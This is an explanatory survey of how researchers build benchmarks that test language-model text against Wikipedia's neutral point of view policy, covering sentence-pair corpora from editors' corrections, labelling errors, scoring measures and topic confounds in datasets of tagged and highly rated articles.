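# Benchmarks for testing language model output against Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy

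## What Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires and what a benchmark can test

Volunteers write and revise Wikipedia in more than 300 languages. Its neutral point of view policy (NPOV) was the first policy that editors wrote for the English edition, in February 2001, as the Wikipedia editor Risker recounts in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026). The policy requires editors to represent every significant view published by reliable sources fairly, proportionately and, as far as possible, without their own bias. Neither local consensus nor any other rule overrides it.

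Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write text that serves much the same purpose as an encyclopedia article, and researchers have built benchmarks to test that text against Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. Wikipedia suits this purpose because its policy is public and detailed, and because the site keeps a record of its editors' changes. However, the policy covers both an article's wording and the published sources behind it, and benchmarks often do not include those sources.

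### The five principles

The policy sets out five working principles. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the same five in its study of how language models apply the policy. The examples here are simplified.

| Principle | Text that breaks it | Text that satisfies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not state opinions as facts | "She is the greatest soprano of her generation." | "Two leading critics have called her the greatest soprano of her generation." |
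| Do not state seriously contested assertions as facts | "The battle killed 4,000 people," where good histories disagree | "Historians' estimates of the dead run from 1,500 to 4,000." |
| Do not state facts as opinions | "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." | "The Earth is round." |
| Prefer nonjudgmental language | "The minister claimed that she had paid." | "The minister said that she had paid." |
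| Indicate the relative prominence of opposing views | "Some hold that the Earth is a globe, others that it is flat." | An account of the globe, with no flat-Earth rebuttal beside it |

The policy forbids stating opinions as facts and also forbids stating facts as opinions, so a writer cannot earn a good score by hedging and attributing every statement. A writer who did this would never present an opinion as a fact, but would present many plain facts as opinions. The policy also does not ban particular words. Editors are careful with "claimed" because it suggests that the speaker may be lying, but they can still use it, so checking text against a list of suspicious words is not enough to test whether it follows the policy.

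### Tone and due weight

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou et al., 2025) is a guide for outside researchers, written by a team mostly from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. It divides the policy into tone and due weight. Tone concerns wording and includes the first four principles in the table. Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight just as important as tone and often much harder to assess.

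The shape of the Earth shows how proportion differs from equal treatment. Some people today believe that the Earth is flat, but an article on the Earth that gave their view half its space would badly misreport the sources, which describe a globe. A compromise between the two views would be no better, since no reliable source supports one. English Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore does not directly mention modern flat-Earth belief. An article about the flat Earth as an idea, however, can spend most of its length on the belief and its history, provided that readers can always tell which view is the minority one and how the majority view differs. So the right share for a view depends on the subject of the article as well as on the sources.

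The policy requires an impartial summary of reliable sources, but the sources themselves need not be impartial. Johnson and colleagues point out that such a summary may be quite positive or quite negative because its sources are. They also distinguish bias from reliability, since a government publication may give only the official view and still be a highly reliable source for what that view is. A view's prominence among editors or the general public does not affect how much weight it should get. When reputable sources of similar standing contradict one another, editors should describe both positions and work for balance, but they have to check the sources first to know whether such a conflict exists. A test that rewards giving two political camps equal space doesn't measure NPOV unless its makers have also checked the sources.

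In 2003, Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, offered a rough method for deciding how much weight each view should get. Editors should easily be able to support a majority view with standard reference works, and to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view held by only an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article. This method ranks views but gives no percentages. A text can also give a view too much weight through depth of detail, placement near the top, the choice of pictures and the way it juxtaposes statements, as well as through length, so counting the words each side receives measures only part of what editors mean by weight.

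### Sentence, article and topic area

Johnson and colleagues separate neutrality into three levels, according to how much text is being judged. For a sentence or paragraph, the judge checks whether the wording is appropriate and whether a reliable source supports the claim. A simple classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "biased" and "neutral", can do much of this with only the excerpt, or with the excerpt and one source.

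Ashkinaze and colleagues give the same reason for testing models on biased wording, which is that spotting it does not require outside information. This is plainly true of a phrase like "the greatest soprano", but less true of the line between fact and opinion. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" has the same grammar as a proper report of a scientific dispute, and only a reader who already knows that the point is settled can see the fault. Johnson and colleagues note that the word "dictator" may be slanted in one context and accurately reflect reliable sources in another. A large language model has usually learned enough about the Earth in training to judge the first example without sources. On an obscure subject, though, a wrong answer may come from ignorance of the subject rather than a failure to recognize loaded language, and a score on isolated sentences does not separate the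 two.

To test a whole article, the judge has to assess whether each claim gets the weight that its prominence in reliable sources warrants. This means extracting the claims, estimating how prominent each one is and comparing the result with material outside the article. The sources that the article cites are the obvious choice for comparison, but an article can summarise poor sources accurately. The alternative is a wider set of sources that the researcher thinks editors ought to have used, which makes the researcher's judgement part of the test. Wikipedia has no fixed list of approved sources. Editors decide reliability by context, and on English Wikipedia they accept HuffPost, for instance, on subjects other than politics. Current controversies are harder to test because too little time has passed for anyone to sort the sources into schools of thought.

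The widest level is the topic area, where neutrality depends on which articles exist and how thorough they are. Each article about a conflict may be fair on its own while the collection covers one side's crimes and omits the other's. Johnson and colleagues cite research on English Wikipedia's coverage of US politics that traced bias at this level largely to gaps in coverage, and much less to the text of existing articles. A test that uses single passages cannot detect such bias. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a topic area would be its answers to a set of related questions, read together.

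According to Johnson and colleagues, most quantitative research has focused on tone. More tools exist for measuring tone, and researchers can assess it from an article's content without working out what is missing.

### Recognising, rewriting and writing

The simplest benchmark task is recognition, in which the model labels a sentence as biased or neutral. This can test for tone, but testing for due weight would require giving the model a whole article and the sources on its subject, which would make each test item far longer and more expensive to prepare.

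In a rewriting task, the model receives a biased sentence and has to produce a neutral one. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested models on both recognizing and rewriting biased sentences, using sentences from before and after Wikipedia's editors had corrected them for neutrality. They state that the full policy also covers the proportion of views and that they tested only the language. This limit comes from the format, because rewriting a sentence can remove a loaded adjective or attribute an opinion to the person who holds it, but cannot correct the omission of a major view elsewhere in the article. If the model adds a missing view from memory, an editor has to check the addition.

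A test of writing from scratch gives the model only a title or a question, such as whether nuclear power is safe. The model chooses which views to mention, in what order and at what length, so the test can measure due weight as well as tone. This task is also the closest to what a chatbot does for its users. Scoring it takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish how reliable sources divide on nuclear safety before anyone can judge whether the answer is balanced.

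### Answer keys and measures

Every benchmark needs an answer key to score a model's output against. For recognition tasks, the key is a label on each sentence. For rewriting tasks, it is usually the editor's revised sentence, although that is generally only one of many acceptable revisions. An open answer has no single correct text, so its key has to be looser, perhaps a reference article, a list of views the answer should include, or a set of written criteria.

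People can apply such criteria by hand, but it is faster to use a model judge, a language model that scores text, including text by other models. Johnson and colleagues advise caution with model judges, partly because nearly all commercial models have trained on Wikipedia. They are also wary of sentiment analysis, an older shortcut that rates text as positive or negative. It does not usually distinguish a neutral account of somebody's death from a hostile account of something harmless, and only the hostile account violates the policy.

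Two measures describe how well a system finds bias. Precision is the share of its flags that were right. Recall is the share of what it should have flagged that it did flag. Take a test set of 100 biased and 100 neutral sentences, and suppose that a model flags 80 of the biased ones and 40 of the neutral ones:

- recall = 80 / 100 = 80%
- precision = 80 / (80 + 40) = 67%

A model that flagged all 200 sentences would have 100% recall and 50% precision, so neither figure means much without the other.

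Precision also depends on the share of sentences that are biased. Suppose the same model checks 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are biased. It still catches 80% of the biased sentences, or 40, but it also wrongly flags 40% of the 950 neutral ones, or 380. Its precision falls to 40 out of 420, a little under 10%. Ashkinaze and colleagues used equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences for their recognition task. That is a sensible way to compare models, but precision on such a set will overstate how useful a model would be to an editor checking ordinary articles, where biased sentences are presumably much rarer.

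The same measures work for rewriting if the scorer counts changed words instead of flagged sentences. Ashkinaze and colleagues reported high recall but low precision when they had OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best models, neutralise biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes that the editors had not made. Low precision need not mean bad writing, because the editors' version is only one of the acceptable ones.

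### Wikipedia's rules on model-written text

Fair answers to disputed questions matter to anyone who uses a chatbot, and more immediately to Wikipedia's editors, because people paste model-written text into articles. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected model-written articles for speedy deletion. A guideline followed on 24 November, under which models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles.

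Editors accepted a stricter version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The guideline prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, if the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. The text that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduced a week later allowed "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements", which is slightly narrower. The rule is formally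 a content guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows for exceptions, though news reports called it a policy or a ban. The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

The guideline's stated reason is that model-written text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", but it doesn't specify which. The three core policies are NPOV, verifiability (readers must be able to check claims against published sources) and the rule against original research. The restriction is therefore weak evidence that models write with a slant. The editors who spoke to Adair talked about issues other than slant, mainly the volume of text and the value of human authorship. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was worried about AI agents that can edit around the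 clock and do damage on a scale no human editor could match.

The more specific complaints concern verifiability. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel discussion held in September 2026 by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings Wikipedia editing into university courses. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to tie a particular claim to a particular source. Ross also said that people who wanted to promote a product or a cause on Wikipedia once had to work at imitating its neutral style, and that AI has removed this barrier. If that is right, a good score for tone is weaker evidence than it used to be. It shows that a model can produce the style, but not whether the sources support the text or whether the text presents views in proportion.

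The March 2026 guideline also affects which benchmark results English Wikipedia could use. It prohibits having a model rewrite another editor's slanted sentence, however neutral the result, but a model that only flags the sentence for a person to fix writes no article content. Recognizing bias therefore has a clearer use there than rewriting it. The guideline makes an exception for an editor's own writing, but warns that a model may do more than the editor asked and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Low precision in rewriting is a rough measure of unrequested changes, but only a check against the sources can detect whether they still support the text.

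## Collecting biased and neutral sentence pairs from editors' corrections

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of every article. When editors save a change, they can attach an edit summary, a short comment on what they did and why. Some editors who fix a slanted sentence write "NPOV" in the summary. A program can search the summaries for that term and extract the sentence from before and after the change. Because an editor has already judged each biased-neutral pair, researchers can gather hundreds of thousands of them without paying anyone to label the text. However, an edit summary is only indirect evidence of whether a particular sentence was biased.

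### Finding the biased word

For *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) collected edits from 7,464 articles that editors had at some point marked as neutrality disputes. They searched about 2.7 million saved versions of these articles for changes whose summary mentioned "POV" or "NPOV". They excluded changes that involved more than five words, only added a link, or were shorter than four characters, which left 16,819 edits. They then built a test from the 2,235 sentences in which the editor had changed just one word for neutrality.

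The task is to identify the biasing word in a sentence that an editor had found biased, and the right answer is the word the editor changed. The team used a simple statistical classifier based on each word, its neighbours, and whether they appeared in lists of hedges, opinion words and verbs such as "claim". It identified the right word in 34% of 230 test sentences, compared with 10% using Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid and 2% by random guessing.

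The team also collected ten answers per sentence from crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. The most common answer matched the editor's word 37% of the time, and individual answers matched it 30% of the time.

These scores are low partly because only one word per sentence counts as correct. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", both the crowdworkers and the program picked "eschew", but the editor had changed "orthodox". Pairs of crowdworkers chose the same word 41% of the time, compared with 5% for random picks, so they agreed with each other more often than with the editor. Some editors may have made unusual choices, or known something about the article that the crowdworkers did not.

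### The Wiki Neutrality Corpus

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They built their Wiki Neutrality Corpus from English Wikipedia in five steps:

1. They searched edit summaries for reasons related to NPOV and collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019.
2. They dropped revisions that changed more than one sentence, fewer than four characters or more than half of the words, and those in which more than half of the words were proper nouns.
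3. They dropped revisions that fixed spelling or grammar, added references or links, or changed tables or punctuation.
4. They matched each old sentence with its new version by comparing nearby sentences and choosing the match with the highest BLEU score.
5. They discarded pairs whose two halves differed greatly in length.

BLEU measures how much wording two texts share. It comes from machine translation, where it compares a program's output with a human translation. For each length *n* from one to four words, *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the first text that also occur in the second. The score combines the four shares:

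BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which is below 1 if the first text is shorter than the second and equals 1 otherwise. The corpus includes the pair "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR" and "Most of the gameplay is based on DDR" (DDR is a dance video game). The two sentences share 6 of 8 single words, 4 of 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 2 of 5 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 0.54. An unrelated sentence from the same paragraph would usually score close to zero, so the highest score is a good guide to which sentence replaced which.

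The finished corpus has a main set of sentence pairs, a subset of those pairs in which the editor changed only one word, and a separate set of neutral sentences. The neutral sentences appeared next to a corrected sentence, and the editor did not change them.

| Part of the corpus | Size | Mean length in words | Mean number of words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All biased-neutral pairs | 181,496 pairs | 28.2 | 4.05 |
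| Pairs with one word changed or deleted | 55,503 pairs | 26.2 | 1 |
| Unedited neutral sentences | 385,639 sentences | 22.6 | 0 |

Pryzant and colleagues trained and tested their rewriting systems on the one-word subset, using 1,000 pairs for the final test. They acknowledged that these pairs are probably among the simplest cases of bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested language models on pairs from the full set, which makes the task more realistic and probably harder.

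The filtering rules favour precision, so they discard some real corrections to keep out false ones, and some of these losses are systematic. Turning "his" into "their" takes only three character changes, so a revision that did nothing else falls below the minimum. The rules also exclude corrections in which an editor added a source or rewrote several sentences. Those are the obvious ways to fix a problem of due weight, so the corpus consists almost entirely of corrections to tone.

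Neutrality edits were most common in subjects such as history, politics and philosophy, and least common in subjects such as meteorology and landforms. Editors with less than a month's experience made 15% of them, but 34% of a random sample of other edits. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that senior editors usually do the complex work of neutralising text. The search method may also explain part of the difference, because it finds only edits whose summaries mention "NPOV", and newcomers may be less likely to write this. *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which editors referred to policies in their summaries more often as they gained experience.

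### Framing, epistemological and demographic bias

Recasens and colleagues found two kinds of biased wording in a sample of 100 edits, framing bias (57%) and epistemological bias (43%). Pryzant and colleagues added a third, demographic bias. The pairs in this table come from their corpus.

| Type | Definition | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Subjective or one-sided words that express a point of view | "Go is the deepest game in the world." | "Go is one of the deepest games in the world." |
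| Epistemological | Wording that subtly makes a claim seem more or less believable | "He started writing books revealing a vast world conspiracy" | "He started writing books alleging a vast world conspiracy" |
| Demographic | Wording that assumes something about a gender, race or other group | "A lead programmer usually spends his career …" | "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity." |

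Epistemological bias is usually the hardest to see, because the sentence may not contain an opinion word. For example, the phrase "revealing a conspiracy" implies that the conspiracy exists. Word choice can also cast unwarranted doubt, as when "claimed" introduces a statement that nobody disputes.

Framing bias corresponds roughly to the policy's rule on nonjudgmental language, and epistemological bias to its rules on facts and opinions. The five principles don't mention demographic assumptions, but editors evidently cite NPOV when they correct them. Pryzant and colleagues labelled 500 of their pairs by hand and classed 57.7% as framing bias, 25.0% as epistemological and 11.7% as demographic. The remaining 5.6% were not corrections of bias.

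### WIKIBIAS and labelling by hand

In *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) wanted a cleaner set. They collected 557,860 neutrality-related revisions from 2004 to 2021, about 0.1% of all revisions in that period. Applying nearly the same filters as Pryzant's team and removing duplicates left 214,987 pairs, from which they drew 4,099 at random for people to label.

An undergraduate and a high-school intern first matched words in the old sentence to the corresponding words in the new one, to isolate each change. Two other annotators, both native English speakers with a college-level education, then labelled each change as framing, epistemological, demographic or no bias. Training took 30 days and used 499 practice pairs. For quality control, both annotators labelled 40 examples in every batch of 200, and the first author discussed any disagreements with them until all three agreed.

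The annotators accepted 3,400 of the 4,099 pairs, or 83%, as corrections of bias. Their agreement on whether a change concerned bias was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier attempts to label sentences directly had produced much less agreement. Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, released what was then the largest set of statements labelled for biased language. Zhong and colleagues put the agreement among the crowdworkers who labelled it at only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale.

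Careful training must have helped the WIKIBIAS annotators label consistently, but they also saw both versions of each sentence, so they could see from the corrected version what the editor objected to. Their consistency is not a fair target for a model judging a single sentence without the corrected version.

In WIKIBIAS, annotators separately labelled each of the 5,148 changed words or phrases in the 4,099 original sentences, and classed 3,593 (70%) as bias. More than half of the biased items were longer than one word, so a test restricted to one-word edits leaves out most of the bias that editors correct. Of the biased items, 74% were framing, 22% epistemological and under 4% demographic. The demographic share is about a third of the figure for the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. WIKIBIAS counted phrases and the Wiki Neutrality Corpus counted sentence pairs, but the gap is large enough to make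 scores for particular types hard to compare across the two sets. WIKIBIAS also has only 131 demographic examples, too few to show much about that type.

Ashkinaze and colleagues preferred the Wiki Neutrality Corpus to WIKIBIAS because they wanted edits like those a model would process on Wikipedia, without heavy filtering. That is reasonable for a tool that would work through edits flagged by editors. The hand-labelled WIKIBIAS pairs are better for comparing models, though, because they have fewer wrong labels, so models are less often penalized for correct answers.

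Researchers still use both the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and WIKIBIAS. In *On the effective transfer of knowledge from English to Hindi Wikipedia* (2024), Das, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 pairs from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and about 2,000 from WIKIBIAS, then tested it on 431 biased sentences from WIKIBIAS and their corrections. *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard WIKIBIAS split of 5,028 training, 1,066 validation and 2,104 test sentences. *WETBench* (2025) extends the Wiki Neutrality Corpus to Portuguese and Vietnamese. Since both English sets come from the same edit history, anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should first remove the pairs they share.

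### Where the labels go wrong

Editors sometimes cite neutrality when they are changing something else. In one pair from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, the editor replaced "the Battle of Bassorah" with "the Battle of the Camel". Both names refer to the same battle and neither expresses an opinion, but the corpus labels the original sentence biased and the edited one neutral.

Estimates of how often this happens range from 5.6% in the sample of 500 pairs that Pryzant and colleagues checked to 17% in the full hand-labelled WIKIBIAS set, with about 13% in the 499 WIKIBIAS practice pairs. The gap is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The WIKIBIAS annotators examined each change separately, which may have made them stricter, and their pairs came from a somewhat different set of revisions. The 17% figure is based on far more pairs, so it is the safer estimate for someone planning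 to use unchecked pairs.

Edit summaries are often incomplete as well. Šakota and colleagues examined 100 edits to English Wikipedia from August 2023 and judged about 35% of the summaries misleading, generally because they were too vague or mentioned only part of the edit. Only 30–40% gave a reason for the change. These figures cover all kinds of edits and may differ for neutrality corrections, but they suggest that a search for "NPOV" misses many real corrections. An editor whose summary mentions only neutrality may also have made other changes to the same sentence. If a rewriting test uses the editor's whole revision as its answer key, a model will lose points for not making those unrelated changes.

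The corrected sentence may still be biased. "One of the deepest games in the world" is an opinion stated as fact, and the lead programmers are still "mired in obscurity" after the correction. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a correction that made a sentence worse. The original said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions, and the editor changed this to the stronger claim that it "treats" them. In another case, an editor removed "awesome" from a description of a wrestler's raps but kept "gimmick", which the models removed. That example is less clear, since "gimmick" is the usual wrestling term for a performer's character. Hand-labelling did not solve this problem in WIKIBIAS, because the annotators decided only whether the original sentence was biased, and every corrected sentence counts as neutral.

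Other sentences are biased only in context. Recasens and colleagues found one editor replacing "pointed out" with "said", and another replacing "clearly states" with "points out". Both edits can be right, because "pointed out" implies that a statement is true, which is fine if reliable sources accept it and biased if only one side does. A reader can't tell which case applies from the phrase alone.

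In the tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, some of the biased sentences that models missed most often have no obvious fault. Examples are the claims that people "can see far over the great plains of illinois" and that a bill "protects americans against discrimination based on their genetic information". The editor may have objected to "great" or "protects", or may have been changing something else. Without the article, neither a person nor a model can tell whether the label is wrong or just hard to guess.

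Editors disagree, and each pair records one editor's decision at one moment. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a study that found 142 rewrites of 39 facts in Wikipedia's article on clean coal technology over three years. An editor with strong views can cite NPOV when removing a fair but unwelcome statement. Johnson and colleagues warn that an edit that seems to break the policy may have an innocent explanation. For example, text about a controversy may disappear because an editor is moving it to its own article or because editors are looking for better sources, and it may return in a later edit.

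The published filters for the Wiki Neutrality Corpus do not check whether a correction lasted. Zhong and colleagues went a little further by keeping only the latest revision when several started from the same sentence. This removes contradictory duplicates but relies on the last editor being right. The age of an edit also matters, because both sets reach back to 2004, when Wikipedia's rules on tone and sourcing were still developing.

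### Corrected or unedited neutral sentences

A recognition test needs neutral sentences as well as biased ones. In the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, the neutral sentences can come from the corrected half of each pair or from the 385,639 sentences that editors left unchanged.

Unedited sentences make the test easier because a model could tell them from biased ones without recognising loaded wording. They are almost six words shorter on average than the sentences in the biased-neutral pairs, so a program could beat chance by labelling every long sentence biased. They probably also cover different subjects, some of which, such as a person's birthplace, leave little room for bias, and a model could learn to recognise those subjects instead. The neutral labels are also weak evidence that the sentences are neutral, because the editor may have fixed one sentence without checking the ones around it.

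Using the corrected halves of the pairs as the neutral sentences removes most of these clues. Both groups then cover the same subjects in the same articles, and each corrected sentence shares most of its words with a biased one. To do well, a model has to respond to the few words the editor changed, which makes the test harder and its result easier to interpret. A small difference in length remains because editors cut more than they add. In the sample Ashkinaze and colleagues analysed, editors removed 2.4 words per sentence and added 1.4, not counting common words such as "the".

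Paired tests are more sensitive to one kind of label error. If neither sentence in a pair is biased, as with the two names for the battle, a perfect judge calls both neutral and gets one of them marked wrong. If a share *n* of the pairs are like this, a perfect judge can expect an accuracy of at most 1 − *n*/2. This limit is about 97% if 5.6% of pairs are mislabeled in this way, and 91.5% if 17% are. Bias that shows only in context lowers the limit further, by an unknown amount.

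If 5.6% of the sentences labelled biased were actually neutral, that would not explain the models' poor scores on this corpus. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly relabelled that share of their biased sentences as neutral and recalculated the results 1,000 times, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

A benchmark can also show a model both sentences in a pair and ask which is more neutral. "One of the deepest games" is still an opinion, but it is milder than "the deepest game", so the question has a right answer even though neither sentence is fully neutral. The comparison doesn't help when the editor changed something unrelated to neutrality or made the sentence less neutral. It may also favour a model that has seen the corrected sentence before, since that version is more likely to have stayed on Wikipedia and ended up in the training data.

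Unedited sentences are still useful for estimating how often a model would wrongly flag sentences in an ordinary article.

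## Building test sets from highly rated, flagged or matched articles

Biased-neutral pairs mostly test tone. To test due weight, researchers need whole articles that someone has already judged for neutrality. Wikipedia's editors make such judgements when they award a small share of articles Featured or Good status after a review, and when they tag articles for problems such as disputed neutrality or promotional writing. Researchers use the rated articles as examples of neutral text and the tagged ones as examples of non-neutral text. They can then test whether a model can tell the two groups apart, or train a classifier on them to score text that a model has written.

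### How articles gain and lose these labels

Any editor can nominate an article for Good status. One reviewer who has not contributed much to the article checks it against six criteria. The neutrality criterion requires the article to represent viewpoints fairly, without editorial bias and with due weight for each. Featured status is harder to get. Several reviewers comment on the nomination, and a coordinator decides whether they have reached a consensus. The Featured criteria also require fair and unbiased presentation, along with a representative survey of the literature, which matters for judging due weight.

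An article keeps its status until someone asks for a new review and editors agree that it no longer meets the criteria. That can take years while people keep editing the text, so the version that passed the review is a safer example than the current one. Both sets of criteria also exclude articles in the middle of an edit war. This makes the label more reliable but probably leaves out many current controversies, where a neutrality test would be most useful.

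Editors can add a tag without review. The instructions for English Wikipedia's "POV" neutrality tag ask the editor who adds it to explain the problem on the article's discussion page. Other editors may remove the tag when they agree that they have solved the problem, when nobody has explained the problem, or when the discussion has stopped. A tag may therefore be missing because editors lost interest.

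Ferschke, Gurevych and Rittberger (2013), in *The Impact of Topic Bias on Quality Flaw Prediction in Wikipedia*, checked whether a person would agree with the tags. For each of 12 kinds of flaw, an annotator read ten tagged and ten untagged articles without knowing how many there were of each. Her agreement with the editors, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for both disputed neutrality and advertising (16 of 20 articles each) and 0.40 for unencyclopedic tone (14 of 20). She did no better than chance on articles tagged for copy-editing, which the researchers attributed to the tag covering the whole article when the faults may be in a small part of it. With one annotator and 20 articles per flaw, these estimates are rough, but they suggest that neutrality tags are informative and far from perfect.

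### Promotional articles against untagged and rated ones

Lipka and Stein's *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia* (2010) was an early use of ratings as labels. It predicted Featured status from writing style, measured by how often each sequence of three characters occurs. Bhosale, Vinicombe and Mooney applied similar methods to neutrality in *Detecting Promotional Content in Wikipedia* (2013). They compared about 13,000 articles that editors had tagged for promotional tone with 26,000 untagged articles and with about 11,000 Featured and Good articles. They used 70% of each group to build statistical models of its style, then trained and tested classifiers on the rest, with equal numbers of promotional and other articles in each test.

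They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.73.

| What the classifier used | F1 against untagged articles | F1 against Featured and Good articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual words | 0.821 | 0.931 |
| Models of style (word, character and grammar patterns) | 0.914 | 0.950 |
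| 58 general measures, such as length, links, references and number of edits | 0.867 | 0.986 |
| All of these | 0.940 | 0.989 |

The near-perfect score against rated articles is the less impressive of the two. The most informative measures there were the number of references and the number of references per section, and a classifier using only the ten best measures scored 0.988. Rated articles are long and thoroughly sourced because the criteria require it, so a program can recognise them without judging whether any sentence is promotional. Untagged articles resemble the promotional ones in length and number of references, and the models of style were the most useful for telling them apart. Bhosale and colleagues consider this comparison closer to real conditions on Wikipedia.

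Such a classifier, if used to score a chatbot, could group its answers with the advertisements however neutral their wording, because they are usually short and have no Wikipedia-style reference list. Deleting the references from every article before training would help, but a classifier using only individual words still scored 0.931, so the text itself differs in other ways, perhaps including subject and polish.

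People can also conflate quality with neutrality. In the labelling task for *More Than Words* (2021), participants read snippets from 50 articles and decided whether each article was promotional or "regular". The instructions defined a regular article as one that is well written, accurate, verifiable and neutral throughout, which leaves no obvious place for an article that is neutral but clumsy and poorly sourced.

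### Why an untagged article may not be neutral

An untagged article may be neutral, or it may have a problem that no editor has tagged. PAN's *Wikipedia Quality Flaw Prediction 2012* (2012), a competition in detecting tagged flaws, treated the lack of representative unflawed examples as the central difficulty. Bhosale and colleagues read untagged articles that their classifier had flagged as promotional. Many did seem promotional, although each counted as an error because it had no tag. Others were just badly written, with long lists of nouns, too many superlatives and phrases like "many believe".

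The classifier also missed some tagged articles that used neutral language, including biographies that listed every qualification and achievement of their subject, like a résumé. Each statement in such an article may be plain and factual, but the writer's selection of facts is at fault, which is closer to a problem of due weight than of tone. These articles are therefore useful test items, even though a classifier based on style will tend to get them wrong.

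Rated articles are less likely to have unnoticed faults because somebody has at least looked for them, but they make the comparison too easy, as the reference counts show. A test maker who uses both groups, as Bhosale and colleagues did, can see how much the score depends on which group is used.

### When the topic gives the answer away

Editors tag some subjects more than others. Articles on companies and living people presumably get more advertising tags than articles on rivers, because companies and people have reason to promote themselves. The corrections that Pryzant and colleagues collected were also spread unevenly across subjects. If tagged and highly rated articles cover different subjects, a model can do well on the test by recognising the subject, a problem researchers call a topic confound.

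In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 highly rated articles, of which 5% are about companies, and 1,000 tagged articles, of which 60% are about companies. A program labels every article about a company "not neutral" and everything else "neutral". It gets 950 of the highly rated articles and 600 of the tagged ones right, for a score of 77.5%. Someone who saw only the score might think the program had learned a good deal about neutrality, though it never examined the wording or balance of any article.

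Ferschke and colleagues measured this effect on real articles. From a January 2012 copy of English Wikipedia, they collected articles with each of 12 tags, including 7,332 tagged for advertising and 5,086 for disputed neutrality. They then compared two sources of unflawed examples: a random set of untagged articles, and a set of articles that had once carried the same tag, each in the version from which an editor had just removed it. Because editors had applied the same tag to the second set, its subjects should be much the same as those of the tagged articles.

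To check this, they counted how often each of Wikipedia's subject categories occurred in the two groups and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

*A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the numbers of times category *i* occurs in each group. The result is 1 if both groups have the same mix of categories and 0 if they share none. In the invented example, which has only two categories, it would be 0.60. The table shows the figures for the five tags that Ferschke and colleagues classed as concerning neutrality, with the F1 scores of classifiers that used the articles' wording.

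| Tag | Similarity to random articles | F1 with random articles | Similarity to formerly tagged articles | F1 with formerly tagged articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | 0.118 | 0.88 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Disputed neutrality | 0.252 | 0.80 | 0.994 | 0.71 |
| Not a worldwide view | 0.023 | 0.87 | 0.992 | 0.69 |
| Unsupported praise | 0.310 | 0.82 | 0.995 | 0.69 |
| Vague attribution | 0.252 | 0.77 | 0.976 | 0.72 |

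Average F1 across all 12 tags fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The biggest fall, from 0.96 to 0.69, was for a tag that editors use only on articles about fiction, which a classifier can predict largely by recognising the subject.

Topic may not explain the whole drop. Ferschke and colleagues assumed that an article no longer had a flaw once an editor removed the tag. Some of those articles were probably still flawed, which would lower the score of even a perfect classifier. But a second experiment supports topic as an explanation. They took the classifiers trained on matched subjects and those trained on random articles, and tested each on the other's data. For flaws with clear signs in the wording, such as advertising, the classifiers trained on matched subjects did better. Their most informative phrases were mostly signs of the flaw itself, while the classifiers trained on random articles also relied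 on phrases tied to particular subjects.

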